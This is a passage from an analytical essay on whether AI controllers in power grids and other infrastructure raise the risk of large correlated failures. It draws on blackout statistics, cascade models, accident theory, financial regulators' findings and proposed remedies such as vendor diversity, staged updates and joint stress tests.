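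These estimates depend heavily on a few events. Adding one hypothetical blackout of the entire western grid, about 150,000 megawatts, raised the expected cost of large blackouts nearly fivefold. Average blackout size is also a poor measure of whether risk is falling. The long-run average was about 1,500 megawatts, but a one-year average would come within 500 megawatts of that only 15% of the time, and a ten-year average only about half the time. If the average blackout shrank in the decade after a grid operator installed AI controllers, the operator still might not know whether the risk had fallen.

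Local networks have the same problem. Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, studied outages at five US utilities and found values of $\alpha$ between 0.73 and 1.47. A power law with $\alpha\le1$ and no upper limit has an infinite average. Real blackouts have a limit, so Ahmad and Dobson also tried capping the cost at that of a total blackout lasting a month. Even with the cap, four of the five utilities would have needed at least 100 times as much data to estimate the average cost of large events as precisely as the average logarithm of that cost.

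A utility could use the logarithm to measure how heavy the tail is before and after introducing AI controllers. But the comparison would be slow, since one utility needed 11 years to collect 384 large events, enough to estimate $\alpha$ to within about 10%. Those records would also be unlikely to include a joint failure that happens once in 55 years.

*Quantifying distribution system resilience from utility data* (2024) argues for using historical records because they include the effects of weather, ageing equipment, human factors and repair practices, which models struggle to capture. That is a good reason to trust the records when studying existing grids, but they can't include the effects of controllers not yet installed. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026) says the largest possible blackout has probably not happened yet, so it extends the observed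 trend to larger events, while acknowledging that this is uncertain.

Researchers have also found approximate power laws in blackout data from outside North America, including Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China. The evidence for Europe as a whole is less firm. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) cites power-law fits to seven years of European data, but *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) found only moderate support for a power law, because few events were large enough to test the tail of the distribution.

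### Can preventing small blackouts lead to larger ones?

Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007), in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*, attribute the heavy tail to cascading failures. Let $\lambda$ be the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. If $\lambda$ is below 1, one initial failure leads on average to a total of

$$1+\lambda+\lambda^2+\cdots=\frac{1}{1-\lambda}$$

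failures. The total is 2 when $\lambda$ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. At $\lambda=1$, which physicists call the critical point, the number of failures follows a power law. Above it, a single failure can bring down almost everything.

In a simple model of 1,000 identical components, the risk of a very large failure rises quickly with average load. Each component fails at a load of 1, and each failure adds 0.0004 to the load on all the others. At an average load of 0.6, a small initial disturbance usually causes no failures. The critical point is 0.8. At 0.9, the same disturbance has an 80% chance of making all 1,000 components fail.

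To explain why real grids might operate near the critical point, Dobson and colleagues used a simulation called OPA, which combines blackouts with the slow growth of the grid:

1. Demand rises by about 2% a year.
2. Lines fail at random. The simulation rearranges generation to serve as much demand as it can within the lines' limits, and sheds the rest.
3. Each line that reached its limit may then fail too, and the simulation repeats the calculation until no more lines fail.
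4. After a blackout, engineers strengthen the lines involved.

Rising demand brings the simulated grid closer to its limits, and the upgrades after each blackout move it away again. The two effects balance near the critical point, so the grid settles near it without anyone aiming for it. This is an example of self-organised criticality.

In such a system, small blackouts prompt engineers to strengthen weak lines. A measure that prevents small blackouts can delay this work while demand keeps growing, so the next serious disturbance hits a more heavily loaded grid. Dobson and colleagues conclude that an upgrade that at first reduces the number of blackouts could eventually increase the number of large ones.

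OPA contains no AI, but the same thing could happen with a learned controller. Suppose an AI reroutes power so well that minor overloads no longer cause outages, and the utility therefore postpones a new line for ten years. Customers would have fewer short outages, but a fault that the AI couldn't handle would spread further than before. The utility could instead keep its old safety margins and train the controller to relieve the lines whose failure would overload many others. That would lower $\lambda$ and could make both small and large blackouts rarer.

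### Do real grids behave like the model?

OPA leaves out much of what happens in a real blackout. It ignores the timing of events, so it can't represent the difference between a controller that acts in milliseconds and a person who needs ten minutes. It also treats voltage as the same everywhere, so it could not reproduce the Iberian blackout, which spread through rising voltage. Researchers at the University of Manchester built a more detailed model that includes voltage collapse and unstable generators, and it also had a critical point when they ran it on a realistic European grid with 1,000 buses. This result supports the link between heavy loading and large cascades, but not the claim that grids drift towards the critical point by themselves.

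The evidence for that claim comes partly from real blackout records. In *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series*, Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004) compared 15 years of North American blackouts with a simulated sandpile, a standard example of self-organised criticality, and found similar statistics. In *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, Weron and Simonsen used four more years of data from the same database and disagreed. They confirmed the power law for blackout sizes, but found that long gaps between blackouts were more common than the sandpile model predicts. They also found a seasonal pattern, with about 30% of blackouts occurring in July and August.

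In their 2016 paper, Carreras and colleagues replied that the gaps fit random triggers whose frequency changes slowly over the years. They also argued that the grid's response to triggers can't be inferred from their timing. Their reply is reasonable because summer storms and heatwaves would start more blackouts on any kind of grid. It removes an objection to self-organisation but doesn't add evidence for it.

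If each blackout leads to upgrades, past blackouts should affect later ones, and signs of that effect would be more direct evidence. Statisticians measure this kind of memory with the Hurst exponent, which is 0.5 for a series with none. Carreras and colleagues found exponents of 0.60 for the load lost in blackouts on the eastern grid and 0.46 for the load lost on the western one. Only the eastern figure suggests an effect, and it suggests a mild one.

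The heavy tail has other possible explanations. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) attributes it to the sizes of cities, which also follow a power law, and supports this with simulations that include the German transmission grid. A fault that cuts off a city causes a blackout as large as the city's demand. If this is the main cause, preventing small blackouts needn't lead to larger ones, although very large blackouts would still happen. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) uses another cascade model and finds that large networks tend to have either small blackouts or near-total ones. If real grids behaved like that, records of medium-sized blackouts would be a poor guide to the worst case.

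The heavy tail is therefore much better established than the explanation for it. The evidence that preventing small blackouts leads to larger ones comes from simulation, so it isn't a strong reason to reject a controller that prevents small blackouts, though it does justify checking whether the utility is giving up safety margins in return.

### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow raised a similar concern after studying accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that operators don't expect or can't see. In a tightly coupled system, each event quickly leads to the next, leaving little time or slack to intervene.

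Perrow thought that managers of such systems face contradictory demands. Handling unexpected interactions requires people on the spot who can use their own judgement, but tight coupling requires central control and strict procedures. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device creates new interactions. For example, a monitor that switches a building from AI control to a thermostat protects the building but can contribute to a jump in demand across the grid.

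Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, studied organisations that seemed to contradict this prediction, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These "high-reliability organisations" run hazardous operations every day with few serious accidents. They train constantly, treat small errors as warnings and let junior staff make urgent decisions while managers keep an overall view.

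The two schools disagree about whether good organisation can make up for a dangerous design. Perrow's theory is hard to test, because a long period without an accident could mean either that the system is safe or that an accident is still to come. The high-reliability studies covered organisations selected for their good records, so they can't show how often the same practices fail elsewhere.

The high-reliability approach is hard to apply to AI controllers, mainly because operators would get too little practice. A carrier crew launches and lands aircraft many times a day and can learn from each near miss. A fleet of controllers might fail together once in 55 years, and its operators would have few near misses to learn from unless they created them in simulations. The approach also relies on people who can improvise, and many AI controllers are installed so that such people aren't needed.

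### What happens when AI modules depend on one another

*Organising AI for safety* (Gazos, Kahn and colleagues, 2025), a study by sociologists and computer scientists, applies both schools to AI in microgrids. A microgrid is a small local grid that can disconnect from the main one and run by itself. The study reviews research on using AI to forecast demand, detect faults and manage energy.

Their findings only partly support Perrow. He associated automation with tight coupling, but AI can loosen that coupling. A better demand forecast gives operators more time to prepare, and accurate fault detection can isolate a damaged section before the fault spreads. But AI also adds complexity, because a neural network's responses are hard to predict.

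Gazos and colleagues identify combining several AI modules as the greatest danger. An energy management system might rely on a forecast from one neural network and fault reports from another. If the forecast gradually loses accuracy, the system will make poor decisions even though it is working as designed, and the problem can spread to everything that depends on it. They found that the literature had not discussed such interactions because researchers studied each use of AI separately.

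Adding solar panels or batteries to a microgrid changes its structure, so its fault detector needs retraining, and each round can introduce an error. A more detailed fault detector can also take longer to respond, which is dangerous in a small grid where faults develop quickly.

Gazos and colleagues recommend mapping the dependencies between modules, keeping simple local devices that can act on their own, and having a conventional controller ready to take over. These precautions are sensible, but the study analyzes research papers published up to July 2022, when AI in microgrids was still mostly experimental. It identifies ways a system could fail but doesn't measure how often they happen.

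In a 2026 review, Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, looked for evidence across many kinds of infrastructure. They discuss the spread of failures through shared models and how protective AI systems could worsen a disturbance by reacting to one another. A corrupted forecast could also cause a bad dispatch decision, which could trip relays and start an outage across several systems.

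Thapa and colleagues nonetheless call the empirical evidence "sparse". Of the 226 sources they retained, 157 dealt with new capabilities for attack and defence, and only 23 with how failures spread between systems. They caution that these counts measure coverage in the literature, not how often incidents happen. The gap exists partly because failures that cross from one sector to another are hard to observe. The review covers general-purpose AI and security, so it offers little evidence about a small neural network that controls one pump.

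### What financial regulators have found

Financial authorities have treated shared AI models as a systemic risk. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk. It also warned that AI trading systems might take similar positions and sell at the same time. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together authorities from the major economies, focused on firms' reliance on a few suppliers of chips, cloud services and models. It found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring this reliance and lacked good data.

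These warnings describe plausible mechanisms, not reported losses, and some research points the other way. In 2025, two economists at the US Federal Reserve, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, repeated a classic herding experiment with language models as the traders. The models followed the crowd less than people had and relied more on their own information. That doesn't contradict the earlier market simulation, because AI traders may copy one another less but still make the same mistake when their information is wrong.

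Dependence on common suppliers is almost the same problem in power and water as in finance, since a cloud outage affects a pump controller as readily as a bank. Herding is a problem mainly where controllers respond to a shared signal, such as batteries that follow an electricity price. A controller that responds to the water level in its own tank is much less likely to act in step with others.

Regulators also have different tools in the two fields. An exchange can halt trading for an hour, and a central bank can lend to firms that run short of cash. A grid has to balance supply and demand continuously, so nobody can pause it to work out what went wrong. But physical systems often have local reserves that a market lacks, such as a full water tower, which can supply a town for hours without any controller.

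### How concentrated are the suppliers?

Some of the clearest figures come from British finance. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the three most common suppliers in each category accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google received more than 60% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025. These figures don't show how many pumps or substations depend on these companies, because much industrial control still runs on local equipment. Data for power and water would have to come from inventories like New York's.

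With such data, a regulator could calculate the probability that two randomly chosen sites use the same model. If model $i$ runs a share $s_i$ of the sites, that probability is

$$H=\sum_i s_i^2$$

Competition authorities use the same formula to measure market concentration. With three vendors at 50%, 30% and 20%, $H$ is 0.38. If the two smaller vendors had both built their products on one underlying model, $H$ would be 0.5, even though there would still be three vendors. The largest share matters as much as $H$, because it determines how many sites a single flawed model could disable.

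### Which remedies are worth their cost?

A limit on concentration makes joint failures smaller but more numerous. Suppose the company with ten AI controllers buys five from each of two vendors whose failures are unrelated, and cost grows with size to the power of 1.5. The expected losses are:

| Fleet of ten | Expected loss in 1,000 days |
|---|---|
| Conventional controllers | 10.2 |
| One AI model | 2.1 |
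| Two equally good AI models | 1.6 |
| Two AI models, one of which fails twice as often | 2.4 |

The second vendor reduces the expected loss by about a fifth if its controllers are as good as the first vendor's, but increases it if they fail twice as often. A strict limit could therefore do harm in a market with only one good product. If the loss of all ten could start a national cascade, however, it would be worth accepting a worse second product to avoid that.

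Grid operators already hold enough reserve to survive the sudden loss of the largest generator or, in continental Europe, of about 3,000 megawatts. They could treat all the equipment that one AI model can switch off at once as a single unit and limit its size to that reserve. Under the European figure, 10,000 megawatts of AI-controlled batteries and generators would need at least four separate models. Alternatively, if conventional devices limited how fast each site could change its output, one model could safely run more sites.

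Such a limit can't be enforced without a register of shared models. A register costs little compared with a second set of controllers, but its contents would need protection from attackers. Thapa and colleagues warn that tools for listing an AI system's components are still immature. They also point out that knowing where a model came from doesn't prove it behaves safely.

Staged updates are cheap too, and they would have contained much of the damage from the CrowdStrike file. An operator could send a new model to 1% of sites, then 10%, then the rest, which would catch faults that appear quickly. But if a fault appears only in conditions that occur one day in a thousand, a week's trial at sites with similar weather has less than a 1% chance of revealing it. Staging also delays urgent security fixes, so operators need a faster route for those and must accept more risk when they use it.

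Joint stress tests are one way to look for the rare conditions in advance. The Bank of England ran one for conventional finance in 2023 and 2024, with about 50 banks, insurers and funds. Each firm reported how it would respond to the same market shock. The Bank then combined the responses and asked the firms to react again. The exercise showed that some firms were counting on loans that banks might not provide. A similar test for a grid might show that a hundred sites relied on the same reserve.

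Such a test would need to run many vendors' controllers and their fallbacks on one simulated grid. Engineers could simulate a missed weather forecast, a cloud outage or a faulty update, and measure how far the effects spread. Thapa and colleagues propose another useful measure, the time between the start of unsafe behaviour and its containment. Vendors may resist handing over their models, but they could supply sealed copies that the test operator can run but not inspect. Building a simulator good enough to trust would be the larger expense.

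Refusing AI control also causes losses. If the loss from a failure grows with its size to the power of 1.5, keeping the conventional fleet loses about 8 more units every 1,000 days than switching to AI, mostly in ordinary outages. The case for waiting is strongest where one joint failure could disrupt a whole country and nobody has tested the controllers together. It is much weaker for sewers in separate cities, which rarely face the same storm and can't overload one another's pumps.
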